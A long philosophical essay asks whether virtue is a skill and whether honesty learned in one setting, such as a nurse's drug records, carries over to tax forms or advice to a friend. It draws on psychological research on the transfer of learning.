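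At the end of term, 69 per cent of the children who had the lessons passed a multiple-choice test, compared with 27 per cent of the others. A year later the figures were 80 and 52 per cent. The untaught children had improved more, perhaps because they were older or had taken the test before. A podcast for parents also worked at first, but much of its benefit was gone a year later. The team's later trials in secondary schools in Uganda, Kenya and Rwanda covered more than 11,000 students. The share who passed was about 33 percentage points higher in schools that taught the lessons.

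These are large effects for a few hours of teaching. The test used new examples, so the children had not just memorised answers. But the examples were still about health, and the questions prompted the children to be suspicious. A child who passes might still take the remedy when her grandmother recommends it.

In a 2025 trial in the Indian state of Bihar, Priyadarshi Amar, Sumitra Badrinathan and colleagues studied about 13,500 students in 583 villages. Some took a four-month course on health misinformation, while a control group took English classes. The students who took the course became better at telling true claims from false ones. Four months after it ended, they were also better at judging political claims, which the course had not emphasised. Their parents had improved too. Sorting claims on a survey is easier than doubting a message from a friend, but politics is a very different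 subject from health, and political loyalties could easily have interfered.

### Rules, examples and recognition

Teaching an abstract rule helps most when people can connect it to something they already half understand. Lehman and colleagues describe experiments by Patricia Cheng and others in which a short lesson on how obligations work helped students with problems about if-then rules, while even a whole course in formal logic did not. The law of large numbers may have been easy to teach because most people already have a rough version of it from everyday life.

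Teaching a rule with examples works better than teaching the rule alone, as the 64 per cent in Fong's first experiment shows, and it seems to help if the examples come from more than one setting. Gick and Holyoak succeeded by having people compare two stories. When Lehman and colleagues repeated part of their study at the University of California, Los Angeles, third-year students in the social branches of psychology scored 64 per cent on statistics and methods, against 41 per cent for first-years. Students in the branches closer to biology showed no such advantage. The researchers suggest that both groups learned the rules formally, but that only the social psychologists regularly applied them to everyday events. Each group had only 8 to 17 students, so this is only weak evidence. If honesty works in a similar way, the bookkeeper's firm might do more to make her honest on her tax return by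 discussing cases from outside the office than by checking her entries more often.

People also need to recognise a situation as one where the rule applies. *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* (Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues, 1983) found that people reason statistically more often when the role of chance is clear. Fong and colleagues demonstrated this with a story about a traveller who is usually disappointed when she goes back to a restaurant where she had a superb first meal. Only 5 per cent of students with no training in statistics suggested that the first meal might have been lucky. In another version, where the traveller can't read the Japanese menu and chooses by dropping a pencil on it, 50 per cent mentioned luck, although luck affects the first story as well.

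Teachers can give students practice at this kind of recognition. In a trial published in 2020, Doug Rohrer and colleagues had 54 seventh-grade mathematics classes work through the same problems in different orders. Some classes practised one type at a time, so students knew which method to use before reading the question. The other classes practised a mix of types, so students had to choose a method for each problem. On a surprise test a month later, the mixed group scored 61 per cent and the other group 38 per cent. The test problems were similar to those in the lessons, so this was near transfer, but far transfer also requires choosing a method.

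Students also need practice with cases where the rule does not apply. On three of the problems in Fong's study, about 16 per cent of trained people wrongly said that a large sample was too small, compared with 10 per cent of untrained people. On one of those problems, the mistake was less common among people whose worked examples had included a large enough sample.

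## What it means to call virtue a skill

The experiments described so far tested abilities such as remembering digits and judging evidence. Their results apply to the bookkeeper's honesty only if honesty resembles those abilities in relevant ways. Philosophers have compared virtue with skill since ancient Greece, but they have meant different things by the comparison, and the transfer evidence bears only on their claims about how widely a virtue extends.

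### Aristotle's builder and lyre player

Aristotle argues in Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we acquire virtues as we do skills, by exercising them. People become builders by building and lyre players by playing the lyre, and they become just by doing just things. Eyesight is different, because nobody acquires it by practising seeing. But people also become bad builders by building, which is why Aristotle thinks learners need a teacher.

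Learning to be just by practice seems to require people to do just things before they are just. In *Putting Ideals in Their Place*, Russell (2016) explains Aristotle's answer that a beginner can play a tune in a beginner's way before she can play it as an expert does. A junior bookkeeper might likewise report a mistake at first because her manager told her to, and only years later because clients rely on the figures.

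Aristotle distinguished virtues from skills. He thought that skills are for making things, and we can judge a wall without knowing how the builder came to build it. But he thought an act is fully just only if the person knows what she is doing, chooses it for its own sake and acts from a settled character. The philosopher Matt Stichter, in *Virtue as a Skill*, replies that in some skills it also matters how the person came to act. He borrows Ernest Sosa's example of a ballerina, whose performance we would value less if she had made the right movements by accident.

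The comparison with building is about how people become good, not whether someone who has become just towards her customers will also be just towards her children. If Aristotle has a reason to expect that she will be, it comes from his account of practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the capacity to judge well what to do across the whole of life.

### Three claims of different strength

Stichter distinguishes three claims that philosophers make about virtue and skill. The weakest is that virtues have something to do with skills. Linda Zagzebski, for example, denies that virtues are skills but thinks they come with skills, which supply the knowledge of how to achieve the virtue's aim. A kind person who wants to comfort a grieving friend also needs to know how. The moderate claim, which Stichter attributes to Aristotle, is that people acquire virtues much as they acquire skills, and that the two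 have a similar structure. The strong claim is that a virtue is a kind of skill, one that deals with moral matters.

If only the weak claim is true, narrow skills are compatible with broad virtues. A man who is good at comforting children might be bad at comforting a colleague, even though he wants to just as much. The moderate claim makes narrowness more of a worry, because it implies that a virtue depends on what a person has practised. But people can learn two things in similar ways even if one applies more widely than the other.

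Even the strong claim doesn't settle how far a virtue transfers, because the definition of a skill doesn't limit how far it extends. Faloon's memory for digits didn't help him with letters, while students applied what they learned in a statistics course to baseball. If honesty is a skill, we still need to know whether it is more like Faloon's memory for digits or the students' knowledge of statistics.

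The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright rejected the strong claim because virtues aren't confined to particular activities. In *VII: Virtue*, a chapter of *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963), he points out that a skilled chess player is good at chess, but there is no activity of "couraging" that a brave person is good at. Killing a tiger and jumping into cold water can both be brave, though they have little else in common. Stichter would reply that complex skills, unlike tying one's shoelaces, also take many different forms. That is true, but brave acts don't all belong to one activity the way a chess player's moves all belong to chess, unless living counts as an activity.

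### Annas and the skill of living well

Julia Annas, who has done more than anyone to revive the comparison, thinks of virtue as something like skill in living one's life. Commentators disagree about whether she means that virtue is literally a skill. Stichter thinks she does, while Tanaka (2024), in *On Virtues and Skills*, reads her as saying that virtue only resembles one. Her later wording supports Tanaka's reading. In *Virtue, Skill and Vice*, Annas (2016) writes that "virtue involves more than skill" and mentions in particular that virtue aims at the good.

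In a passage from *Intelligent Virtue* (2011) that MacIver (2021) quotes, Annas compares virtue with skills that combine "the need to learn and the drive to aspire", and excludes routines such as getting to work. A learner needs other people to show her how to do the thing well. The drive to aspire leads her to look for the point of what they do, make the skill her own, and keep improving. Annas also expects an expert to be able to give reasons. In her 1995 article *Virtue as a Skill*, which has the same title as Stichter's chapter, she describes skill as requiring a grasp of a field's principles and an ability to reflect on what justifies particular actions.

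On Annas's account, a person who has learned a virtue can respond well to a new kind of situation without first being taught what to do there. Her response will probably be a different type of action from any she has learned, but still an exercise of the same virtue. Suppose a trainee refuses to backdate invoices because her manager always refuses. She has learned a routine, which won't help her with an unfamiliar document. If she understands that someone will rely on the date, she can recognise the same problem in a grant application.

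Annas (2015), in *Which Variety of Virtue Ethics?*, makes the even broader claim that the practical intelligence behind a virtue extends across areas of life and across virtues. She writes that fighting in a battle and coping with cancer are both examples of bravery, because both involve the same kind of reasoning about what is worth enduring. Generosity requires tact and fairness, so a person can't be fully generous without them. Her position is close to the ancient view that anyone who fully has one virtue has them all.

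If this is a definition of full virtue, evidence about transfer cannot refute it. If a soldier is brave in battle but panics in hospital, Annas can say that he was never fully brave. In *Comments on Intelligent Virtue*, Adams (2015) says that Annas offers the unity of virtue as an ideal to aim at, not as a description of anyone's actual character. The evidence is still relevant to whether learning a virtue in the way she describes brings people any closer to that ideal.

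Adams doubts that bravery or honesty is as unified as the skill of playing the piano in different styles and concert halls. A soldier accepts a danger he could run away from, whereas a patient deals with pain and fear she can't escape. Lying, stealing and cheating in a test are wrong for different reasons, and a child may need different habits to avoid each of them. This is a good objection to relying on shared reasoning alone. The soldier and the patient might agree completely about what is worth enduring, but the soldier may have had no practice at lying still for hours in pain.

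In *Habituation and Teaching Are Obsolete*, Curzer (2020) imagines a stingy man called Egbert who tries to become generous by giving his spare change to beggars. He makes some progress, but he has to start again with his colleagues, because they look prosperous and he has only learned to respond to obvious need. Curzer says such practice produces a micro-virtue, in this case generosity to beggars. In his view, Egbert needs practical wisdom to see what different kinds of generosity have in common, which he must acquire through teaching. Egbert is invented, so he isn't evidence that practice works this way, but he is much like the students who knew the fortress story and didn't think to use it.

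### Stichter and moral expertise

Stichter defends the strong claim, most fully in his book *The Skillfulness of Virtue* (2018), and takes his account of skill from psychology. He sees virtue as expertise in self-regulation, which means setting goals, tracking one's progress and adjusting one's behaviour. People build it through deliberate practice, in which they work on something they can't yet do, look for feedback and correct their errors. Someone who wants to be more patient might count how often she interrupts people, practise letting them finish, and ask a friend whether she has improved.

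Stichter cites an estimate that expertise takes about ten years, or 10,000 hours, of deliberate practice. Practice matters less than this figure suggests. A 2014 meta-analysis by Brooke Macnamara and colleagues found that deliberate practice explained 26 per cent of the differences in performance at games and 21 per cent in music. But Stichter's argument depends only on the claim that expertise is hard to reach, from which he infers that full virtue is rare. Virtue comes in degrees, like skill at driving, in which most people become competent and few become experts.

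It is harder to see where the feedback would come from. A driver who presses the brake knows at once whether it worked. But as Russell points out, if you lend money to a friend, he may go away happy and be worse off in the long run. Russell replies that poets and philosophers also have to learn without clear feedback, and some of them become very good. However, Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce observe in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents* that people disagree even about what would count as success in ethics. That makes it difficult to tell who the experts are.

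Unlike Annas, Stichter does not require an expert to be able to justify each decision. He cites Patricia Benner's research on nurses who repeatedly made life-saving decisions in emergencies but often could not fully explain how they knew what to do. Woodcock (2021), in *Thinking the Right Way (at the Right Time) about Virtues and Skills*, thinks Stichter has the easier case to make, since he needs only one possible example of a virtuous person who can't explain every choice. Annas's requirement may still matter for transfer, because someone who can state the reason for what she does has something to apply elsewhere, like the people taught the law of large numbers.

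Stichter's claim about breadth is more modest than Annas's. Expertise comes from experience of particular cases, so experts do best in fairly familiar situations and have to notice when something is new. They may do less well in a truly unusual situation, but usually still better than novices, because few situations are unfamiliar in every respect. On this view, the bookkeeper should be less reliably honest on her tax return than at the office, but more honest than she would have been without her years at the firm. The experiment with altered bridge rules is compatible with this.

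Stichter also leaves open how many skills a virtue contains. The psychologist Darcia Narvaez lists 84 ethical skills, many more than the number of virtues on traditional lists. If honesty consists of several of them, such as noticing that someone has been misled and admitting an embarrassing fact, a person could be expert in one and a beginner in another.

In 1991, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart proposed a third view, in which a moral expert sees at once what to do because she has met so many similar cases. She does not apply a principle that she could take into an unfamiliar setting. This implies that her virtue extends about as far as new situations resemble the ones she knows.

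### Misuse, deliberate mistakes and caring about the right things

Critics of the strong claim point to differences between virtue and skill, but some of these differences are compatible with the claim. James Wallace argued that virtues can't be skills because all virtues are valuable and some skills are not. Zagzebski answered that this shows only that some skills are not virtues. Stichter adds that virtues may well have features that other skills lack, as long as those features come from virtue's connection with morality.

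People can set a skill aside in a way they can't set aside a virtue, and this difference is harder to dismiss. A surgeon on a year's leave is still a skilled surgeon, but someone who could be generous and hasn't bothered all year is not generous. People can also put a skill to bad use. Annas gives the example of a cricketer who takes money from a betting syndicate to play badly at an agreed point in a match. She grants that anyone who can play to win can also choose to play to lose, but argues that someone who learns cricket only to make money, by losing if necessary, hasn't fully acquired the skill because he has never let the standards of the game guide how he plays.

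Annas uses the same idea to explain how people become dishonest. In her example, a young man learns the family business from his honest father but always thinks only about how much money it makes. He picks up his father's knowledge of marketing but not his honesty, and ends up cheating clients. In the same way, the bookkeeper could have learned to keep excellent accounts during her ten years at a strict firm without coming to care much about the truth.

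This reply does not cover people who master a skill first and misuse it later. Woodcock describes a chess player who wins when he wants the prize money and secretly loses on purpose when that pays better. Woodcock still regards him as an expert at chess, which seems right. Woodcock also mentions the tennis champion Andre Agassi, who wrote in his memoir that he hated tennis and had deliberately lost at least one match. Few people would conclude from this that Agassi was unskilled.

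The point about deliberate mistakes goes back to Aristotle, who says in Book VI of the *Ethics* that a deliberate error is better than an accidental one in a skill, but worse in a virtue. If the bookkeeper knowingly enters a false figure to hide a theft, people will think she is less honest, but no less skilled at bookkeeping. They would think much better of her honesty if she had only misread a receipt. A defender of the skill model can reply that the purpose of the mistake matters. If the bookkeeper enters a false figure to see whether a trainee will catch it, and corrects it afterwards, she hasn't been dishonest. Hiding the theft counts against her honesty because she gave up the aim of honesty, so this objection turns into one about motivation.

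Stichter has two replies about motivation. The first is that nobody becomes an expert without strong motivation, because expertise takes years of effort to reach and more to keep. That is true, but the motive may be money or fame, whereas honesty requires caring about the truth. His better reply, which he takes from Gary Watson, is that we judge performers as well as performances. A doctor who can operate superbly but often doesn't try hard is a bad doctor. Dougherty (2020), in *The Importance of Roles in the Skill Analogy*, goes further, arguing that being virtuous is like filling a skilled role well rather than having a skill. These comparisons fit virtue better because a good doctor needs a commitment to her patients as well as skill. But they also bring the strong claim closer to Zagzebski's view that virtue involves skill and something else.

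A virtuous person also needs to know what is worth caring about. A chess player can take winning as the aim and doesn't have to ask how much chess should matter in her life. Jason Swartwood has argued that practical wisdom is itself a skill, like that of firefighters who have to balance several goals at once. Woodcock reports Stichter's reply that even a skill as complex as firefighting does not require people to ask whether its goals are worth pursuing. Stichter therefore accepts that practical wisdom does not fit the skill model, and according to Tanaka, Annas does not count it as a skill either.

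If commitment and practical wisdom are not skills, they might carry over to situations where skills do not, which is one way to answer Kilov's objection. But this answer would need its own evidence, because a manager can care a great deal about fairness at work and hardly think about who does the washing-up at home.

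## The argument that skilled virtue would be confined to its domain

A nurse has worked for fifteen years on a hospital ward that keeps strict records of its morphine. She writes down every dose she gives, asks a colleague to watch when she throws away what is left in a syringe, and reports a missing ampoule before anyone asks about it. While filling in her tax form one evening, she has to decide whether to declare £900 in cash that she earned by looking after a neighbour's mother. The next day, a friend who is about to put her savings into a café asks for her opinion of the plan, which the nurse thinks will fail.

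If her honesty is a skill, her conduct on the ward may tell us very little about what she will do in either case. The argument for this begins with three premises:

1. A virtue is a skill of the kind that researchers on expertise study.
2. Such a skill seldom carries over to situations that share little with those in which the person practised it.
3. Situations that call for the same virtue often share little with one another.

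If all three are true, we should not expect a virtue that someone has trained in one domain to appear in another. Many philosophers also accept a fourth premise, which conflicts with that conclusion:

4. A virtue, by definition, holds across domains.

Anyone who accepts the first three premises must therefore conclude either that virtue is not that kind of skill or that it is narrower than most people suppose.

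### Kilov's case against the skill model

Daniel Kilov published the fullest version of this argument in 2023. He had argued in *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters* (2020) that experts often can't carry their proficiency into fields that seem similar, or cope with changes in their own. In the 2023 paper he asked what this means for virtue, and his answer depends on a distinction between real flexibility and a large stock of prepared responses.

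Kilov explains the distinction with an old story about the Sphex, a wasp that hunts crickets. The wasp drags a cricket to the mouth of its burrow, goes in to inspect, and comes out to pull the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again, and it does this every time. (Kilov notes that real wasps often behave less mechanically.) He then imagines a wasp with an extra instruction for each of many mishaps. This wasp would cope with most of what an observer tried, but would fail when something happened that its instructions didn't cover. A genuinely flexible creature could find a new and suitable response to a situation it had never met.

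Kilov thinks experts are like the improved wasp. They handle a huge range of cases because they have spent years preparing for them. Besides the studies of radiologists and bridge players, he cites professional baseball hitters who could not hit Jennie Finch's softball pitches, although the ball was larger and slower than they were used to. He also cites a 1991 study in which experienced accountants had more trouble than novices applying a tax law that had replaced an older one.

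Kilov offers two tentative explanations for this brittleness. Skilled performance may depend on its usual surroundings, as skiing depends on snow. An expert's mental representations may also become specialised, like a corkscrew, which opens wine better than a pocketknife does but is useless for nearly everything else. He has also wondered whether brittleness resembles overfitting in machine learning, where a program performs perfectly on its training examples but badly on new ones.

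He concludes that defenders of the skill model must give up either the claim that virtues explain what people do across different contexts or the claim that virtues are expert skills. He thinks giving up the first claim concedes too much. We call the nurse honest partly to explain why she reported the missing ampoule and partly to say what she is likely to do elsewhere. If the word applied only to morphine records, her friend would learn nothing from it about whether to believe her.

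Kilov adds that expertise sometimes makes people perform worse than beginners, so a person with a moral skill might do harm in an unfamiliar setting. The nurse could answer her friend the way she hands over a patient at the end of a shift, listing every problem in order of severity. Her answer would be accurate, but it might hurt the friend more than a vaguer answer from someone without her training.

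The contrast between flexibility and a stock of responses is less sharp than the story of the wasp suggests. A chess master often reaches positions that nobody has played before and still plays them well, because they contain patterns she knows. If Kilov replies that she is only drawing on her stock, then a person with a large enough stock of moral responses could also do well in new situations made up of familiar parts. That would depend on how much moral situations have in common, and nearly all of his evidence is about other kinds of skill.

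### Sosa's driver

Kilov's argument resembles an earlier challenge to virtue called situationism. Around 2000, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used psychological experiments to argue that most people lack broad character traits such as honesty, because their surroundings affect their conduct too strongly.

Ernest Sosa replied in 2009 by comparing moral competence with competence at driving, which he defined as a disposition to drive safely and take an efficient route. Weather, poor light, alcohol and phone calls all make people drive worse. Some of these effects must have surprised their discoverers, but nobody concluded that driving competence doesn't exist. Stichter finds the comparison encouraging. Drivers who learn that ice is dangerous can learn to slow down on it, so people who learn what distorts their moral conduct may be able to correct for it too.

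Kilov thinks this reply doesn't answer his own argument. Ice interferes with a skill that the driver has. If the nurse miscounts the ampoules at the end of a night shift because she is tired, her tiredness interferes with her skill in the same way, and she can learn to count twice. But when she fills in her tax form, nothing is interfering with her skill at keeping drug records, because she is doing something else. If skill is brittle by nature, removing interference will not make it transfer to other tasks.

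That seems right. Sosa's comparison suggests that the nurse could learn to be honest about tax by practising it, but she would then be acquiring the virtue a second time, as the argument predicts.

Kilov also says that situationists stress how unreliable people are within one kind of situation, whereas experts are reliable whenever the same situation recurs. This overstates his difference from Doris, who accepts that people can behave consistently when a situation recurs and mainly doubts that their good conduct extends to different situations. Kilov reaches much the same conclusion as Doris, but he argues from what a skill is rather than from experiments on how people behave, so his argument applies only to people who think virtues are skills.

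### When people know how but don't want to

Declaring £900 on a tax form doesn't take years of practice. If the nurse leaves it out, she probably knows what honesty requires but would rather have the money. Shepherd, in *Practical structure and moral skill*, distinguishes moral skill from basic moral competence, which most adults have. A competent person can usually tell right from wrong in everyday life and regularly does what is right. Moral skill means doing so at a high level, even in difficult or unusual situations. Declaring the £900 seems to require only basic moral competence.

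The claim that a virtue is a skill like those in the transfer experiments faces a serious difficulty, because moral failures often have different causes from failures in those experiments. People in the experiments generally wanted to succeed. Steve Faloon was trying to remember the letters, and encouragement did not improve the market children's school arithmetic. When such people fail, they usually lack a method or don't see that one applies. A person who cheats on her taxes often knows how to report her income honestly and sees that she should. Darnell, Gulliford and colleagues (2019), in *Phronesis and the knowledge-action gap in moral psychology and moral education*, cite the psychologist Augusto Blasi's finding that moral reasoning accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variation in moral behaviour.

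Blasi thought that part of the missing explanation was moral identity, or how much being a moral person matters to someone's sense of who she is. If the nurse thinks of herself as an honest person, cheating on the tax form would conflict with that self-image as much as falsifying a drug record would, but it might not if she thinks of accuracy as something good nurses owe their patients. Experiments on memory and reasoning can't show which of these attitudes people form at work, or how far either spreads.

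But this reply raises a problem for defenders of the skill model. In *The Role of Motivation and Wisdom in Virtues as Skills*, Stichter answers his critics that motivation matters in skills too, as a commitment to the aims of the activity. But commitment to the aims of one activity needn't extend to another. A surgeon devoted to surgery may not care about chess. If the nurse's motive is part of her skill at nursing, it could be as narrow as the skill. To explain why she would also care about the tax form, Stichter needs a motive that doesn't depend on any one activity, and such a motive looks more like an addition to skill than a part of it.

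A lack of motivation also can't explain every moral failure. The nurse may want very much to be honest with her friend, yet surround the warning with so much praise that the friend misses it. She needs to know how to tell someone bad news, which people learn by practice. The evidence about skill therefore applies better to the friend's question than to the tax form, even though the tax form looks more like her work.

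### How seldom is "seldom"?

The premise that skill rarely carries over to other domains has strong support, but there are exceptions, as when students applied what they learned in a statistics course to baseball. Transfer seems more likely when people vary their practice, understand the reasons for a method, or compare examples.

Whether the nurse's accuracy would extend beyond record-keeping depends largely on how the ward taught her. If her seniors checked every entry but never explained why, the evidence gives little reason to expect that it would. There is somewhat more reason if they discussed what happens when a false entry misleads the next nurse and compared it with other ways of misleading people.

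Kilov's survey consists largely of cases in which experts did badly outside their domain, and some of these cases are weaker evidence than his argument needs. The story about Jennie Finch, for example, doesn't compare professional hitters with beginners. The professionals did badly against her by their own standards, but ordinary people might have done just as badly or worse. To argue that moral skill is useless outside its domain, Kilov would have to show that people who have it do no better there than people who don't.

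A defender of the skill model could say that true virtue, like true expertise, is rare, so it doesn't matter that learners often fail to transfer what they know. Kilov replies that the best experts have the same limits. He adds that a main attraction of the skill model is that virtue comes in degrees, and that raising the standard would put virtue beyond almost everyone. This is a good reply. If long training made people more flexible, we could expect the most experienced nurses to be the most honest outside nursing, but nothing in the research on expertise suggests that flexibility grows automatically with experience.

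Kilov also considers that Stichter might reply that experts adapt to a new situation faster than other people, even if they start badly. Kilov accepts that this may sometimes be true, but says that expertise often slows people down. His clearest example is the experiment that reversed which letters people had to spot. He says that the trained people took 167 per cent longer to adapt than untrained people. In fact, about 2,400 trials against 1,500 is only 60 per cent longer, though that is still a considerable delay.

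But the reversal was an extreme change, because it made every practised response wrong. Some moral changes are like that. MacIver, in *What's up with the unity of the virtues?* (2021), quotes Annas's example of a trial lawyer who develops adversarial traits in court that would distress her family. A lawyer who has learned to attack every weak point in a witness's story may find it hard to stop when her son explains why he is late, so more training at work could well make her family life harder.

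The nurse's situation is different because a tax form doesn't reward the opposite of what she does on the ward. Her habits should at worst be useless there. The experts in the bridge experiment recovered as they got used to the new rule, which upset their plans without making everything they knew wrong. So there is some evidence for Kilov's reply to Stichter, but it comes mostly from changes that turn an old habit into a mistake.

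### A reason that all three situations share

The nurse's three situations look very different. They differ in subject, in company and in what a false answer would bring her.

| | Drug record | Tax form | Friend's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who relies on her answer | The next nurse and the patient | The tax office | The friend |
| Who might notice a false answer | A colleague, at the next count | Probably nobody | The friend, perhaps years later |
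| What honesty costs her | A few minutes | Tax on £900 | An unpleasant conversation |
| What else she needs | Knowledge of drugs | Simple arithmetic | Tact, and some idea why cafés fail |

In each case, though, someone is trusting her to tell the truth. If honesty consists in responding to that trust, the situations share their most important feature. *Character and Consistency* describes the philosopher John McDowell's similar view that virtue is a reliable sensitivity to the morally important features of one's surroundings. On such a view, the theory of identical elements would predict that honesty carries over from one situation to another. Thorndike counted aims and general principles among the elements that two tasks can share, and "don't mislead people who rely on you" is a principle that applies in the morphine, tax and café cases.

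*Moral Expertise* (2014) compares moral expertise with expertise in a language. The essay holds that expertise is specific to a domain, but a language is an unusual domain. Someone who speaks English well can use it to talk about fishing or divorce, although she may lack some of the vocabulary. The comparison shows that a skill can be limited to one domain and still be useful almost everywhere, but it doesn't prove that a virtue such as honesty is a skill of this kind.

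This reply risks the same circularity as Thorndike's theory, since two situations almost always have something in common if described generally enough. The claim is worth testing only if we name the reason in advance. For instance, if the nurse responds to people's trust, we could predict that she will be more careful with her friend than with the tax office, because trust is easier to see in a friend's face than on a form. If she responds to official paperwork, she should be more careful with the tax form.

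The nurse also has to notice the reason. Most students who had read the fortress story among others needed a hint before they used it. On the ward, the printed columns and the second signature remind her all day that other people depend on her. At her kitchen table, she may think of the £900 only as money she earned by working on her days off. It may never occur to her that somebody is relying on her, and she has a motive not to look for that reason, since acting on it would cost her money.

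If noticing is the difficulty, it may be teachable. Comparing two stories helped students see that a solution applied to a third, and comparison may help in ethics too. *Analogical encoding fosters ethical decision making because improved knowledge of ethical principles increases moral awareness* (2021) reports that such comparison improved people's ethical decisions, and attributes this to their knowing the principles better, which helped them recognise moral issues. Failing to notice a moral issue is also a different fault from not caring about it. Someone who has never thought about why tax offices rely on people's word is in some ways a beginner, and might respond well to a single conversation about it.

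### Shepherd on local moral skill

Shepherd thinks that moral situations differ too much for a shared reason to be enough. He asks how much skill at acting morally a human being could acquire, and concludes that skill covering all or nearly all of life is practically impossible. He takes no position on whether virtue is a skill.

Shepherd argues partly from the familiar point that skill takes a long time to build and transfers poorly between dissimilar fields. He adds that the moral demands of a field depend on how it works. A ski patroller learns to be patient with tourists and calm around badly injured people. A good professor learns to handle power fairly among students and colleagues, and to criticise a student's work without destroying her confidence. Shepherd expects that if the two swapped jobs, both would struggle, morally as well as practically.

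This prediction is plausible, but Shepherd doesn't support it with evidence about people who have changed jobs. It is also hard to separate the moral part of their difficulties from the practical part. If the professor panics beside a skier with a broken leg, she may be as compassionate as ever but not know what to do. If the nurse gives her friend bad advice because she knows nothing about cafés, she isn't being dishonest.

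His point about feedback is stronger. People learn a skill fastest when they find out soon and clearly whether they got it right. The nurse gets this feedback on the ward, where the next count shows whether her record matches the cupboard, but she may never get a response to her tax form. Shepherd observes that a basketball player doesn't easily pick up bad basketball habits in a classroom, but that people form moral habits wherever they are. The nurse therefore gets some practice at leaving things out if she omits the £900 and nothing happens.

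In response to similar worries about feedback, Stichter suggests that moral education should aim at competence, because people get clearer feedback when they do something plainly wrong. Shepherd accepts this point but asks why we should still talk about skill if competence is the goal. The tax form example makes his question more pressing. If people can meet most moral demands with ordinary competence, evidence about experts may be the wrong evidence for most of moral life, whichever side uses it.

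Shepherd believes in moral skill within a particular field, but he calls it precarious. Moral demands extend beyond the roles people have practised. Suppose the colleague who miscounted the morphine is also the nurse's closest friend and begs her not to report it. The nurse was following a routine, and now she has to weigh loyalty against a patient's safety with no time to think. Shepherd compares people in such moments to tennis players returning a serve, who often fail even at the highest level because the conditions are so hard. As a parent, he says, he does not always know whether to be a friend or a disciplinarian, and his skill, if he has any, fails when he is tired or his child enters a new phase.

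### Accepting a narrower virtue

Several philosophers avoid Kilov's dilemma by denying that a virtue has to hold in every situation. Doris went furthest, proposing in *Lack of Character* (2002) that people have local traits, each tied to a particular kind of situation, such as being brave when sailing in rough weather with friends. A person with this trait will be brave on the next such trip, but we can't infer that she will be brave in a fire, or even in a storm with strangers.

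Robert Adams accepts much of this and still believes in virtues. In *A theory of virtue*, Adams (2010) defines virtue as "persisting excellence in being for the good", which means favouring good things in one's attitudes as well as one's acts. He thinks that many ordinary people have some real virtues. According to Bradley's review of *A Theory of Virtue*, the book in which Adams developed this view, virtues consist of modules for different sorts of situation, as physical courage differs from moral courage. They are also frail, because a difficult situation can overcome them. Adams nevertheless considers them excellent in themselves, and thinks that a person can have some without having all.

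Adams does limit how narrow a virtue can be. He says it would be ridiculous to call someone courageous if she showed courage only when sailing in rough weather with friends. We would doubt that she cared about what courage is for, since she might just enjoy sailing or want to impress her friends. By the same standard, the nurse would not be honest if she recorded morphine accurately but was careless with the truth in every other record. She would have some claim to honesty if she were truthful with patients, colleagues and managers, even if she cheated on her taxes.

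Kilov takes the evidence to show that people acquire skills in small pieces, and thinks this brings the skill model close to the kind of trait Adams finds ridiculous. But the skills he describes are broader than that. A radiologist whose training doesn't help her find Waldo can still read thousands of X-rays from patients she has never met. If honesty were only as broad as the radiologist's skill, the nurse could still be honest at another hospital, and probably with most kinds of medical record. That trait would be much narrower than what most people mean by honesty, but broader than the one Doris's sailor has.

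Neera Badhwar argues that a virtue can be confined to particular areas of life. In *Reasoning about Wrong Reasons, No Reasons, and Reasons of Virtue*, she rejects the idea that someone generous with her time towards her students must also be generous towards her parents and siblings. She finds support in a passage where Aristotle says that some people who are cowards in war face the loss of money with confidence. Aristotle thought that bravery in the strict sense belongs to war. Badhwar replies that people who face financial ruin well are brave too, and that if they are, a person's bravery need not extend to everything.

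She thinks most contemporary writers on virtue have already given up the claim that actual people have virtues of unlimited scope, and keep it only as an ideal. She suggests judging the overall pattern instead. We can call a skein of wool red if it is mostly red, despite some black and green strands, and we can likewise call someone fairly kind if they are kind in most important contexts. This makes the fourth premise much less threatening, because a virtue can be a matter of how often and how widely someone acts well, so that a failure in one area counts against it without destroying it.

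In 1996, Badhwar set out a more detailed position, which MacIver quotes. On this view, having a virtue in one domain doesn't guarantee having that virtue, or any other, in another domain. Within a single domain, a person who has one virtue must have the others, so someone who is really kind to her friends must also be just and brave with them. Badhwar also holds that virtue in one domain rules out vice, and ignorance of other people's basic good, in most other domains. So the nurse may fail to be generous or especially honest outside the hospital, but she can't be thoroughly dishonest nearly everywhere else.

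This last claim also predicts that something carries over, so Badhwar still faces the question of transfer. The prediction is modest, and it may be true for a reason unrelated to skill. MacIver suggests that people who want to do good in the world are led to work on several virtues at once. He compares this with physical strength. Someone who can lift heavier weights than you will probably beat you at arm-wrestling, although the two use different muscles and one doesn't guarantee the other. The nurse's honesty at work and her honesty at home might be connected in that way, because both come from her caring about other people and not because one causes the other.

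On the narrower view, if the friend knows only that the nurse is honest on her ward, the friend has some reason to believe her about the café, but less than the friend thought. Annas would add that a divided life is a poor ideal even where it is possible. A person who lives by different values in different places will sometimes have to deal with both sets of values at once, and will find the conflict painful and hard to predict.

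### Practical wisdom as the general part

Perhaps the parts of virtue that come from practice are narrow and something else connects them, the obvious candidate being Aristotle's practical wisdom. Darnell and colleagues point out that, for Aristotle, a practically wise person deliberates about what is good all things considered, and not just about what is good for one practical undertaking, as a skilled person does.

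They describe two functions of practical wisdom that would help the nurse. It would enable her to see what matters morally in a situation, so she would notice that she was deceiving someone when she left out the £900. It would also help her weigh conflicting considerations. No rule from the ward settles what to do when honesty favours telling her friend that the café will probably fail, and kindness favours thinking about when and how to say it.

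If this capacity is not a skill, the evidence about expertise does not apply to it directly. But defining practical wisdom as good judgment in every area of life only describes what the nurse would need, without showing that anyone has it. We would still have to find out whether people who acquire good judgment in one area have it in others, which is what Kilov and his opponents disagree about. Badhwar thinks they often don't, and that a person can be practically wise about money but not about war.

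In *Intelligent Virtue*, Annas considers a form of this difficulty: a soldier and a person caring for someone with Alzheimer's disease need different virtues, so if a fully virtuous person must have them all, she would seem to have to live both lives. According to MacIver, Annas answers that having a virtue doesn't depend on having equal opportunities to exercise it. He objects that this abandons the comparison with skill, because nobody has a concert pianist's ability without having had the chance to practise. His objection is fair against anyone who uses practice to explain how virtue develops and then appeals to practical wisdom for situations in which the person has had no practice.

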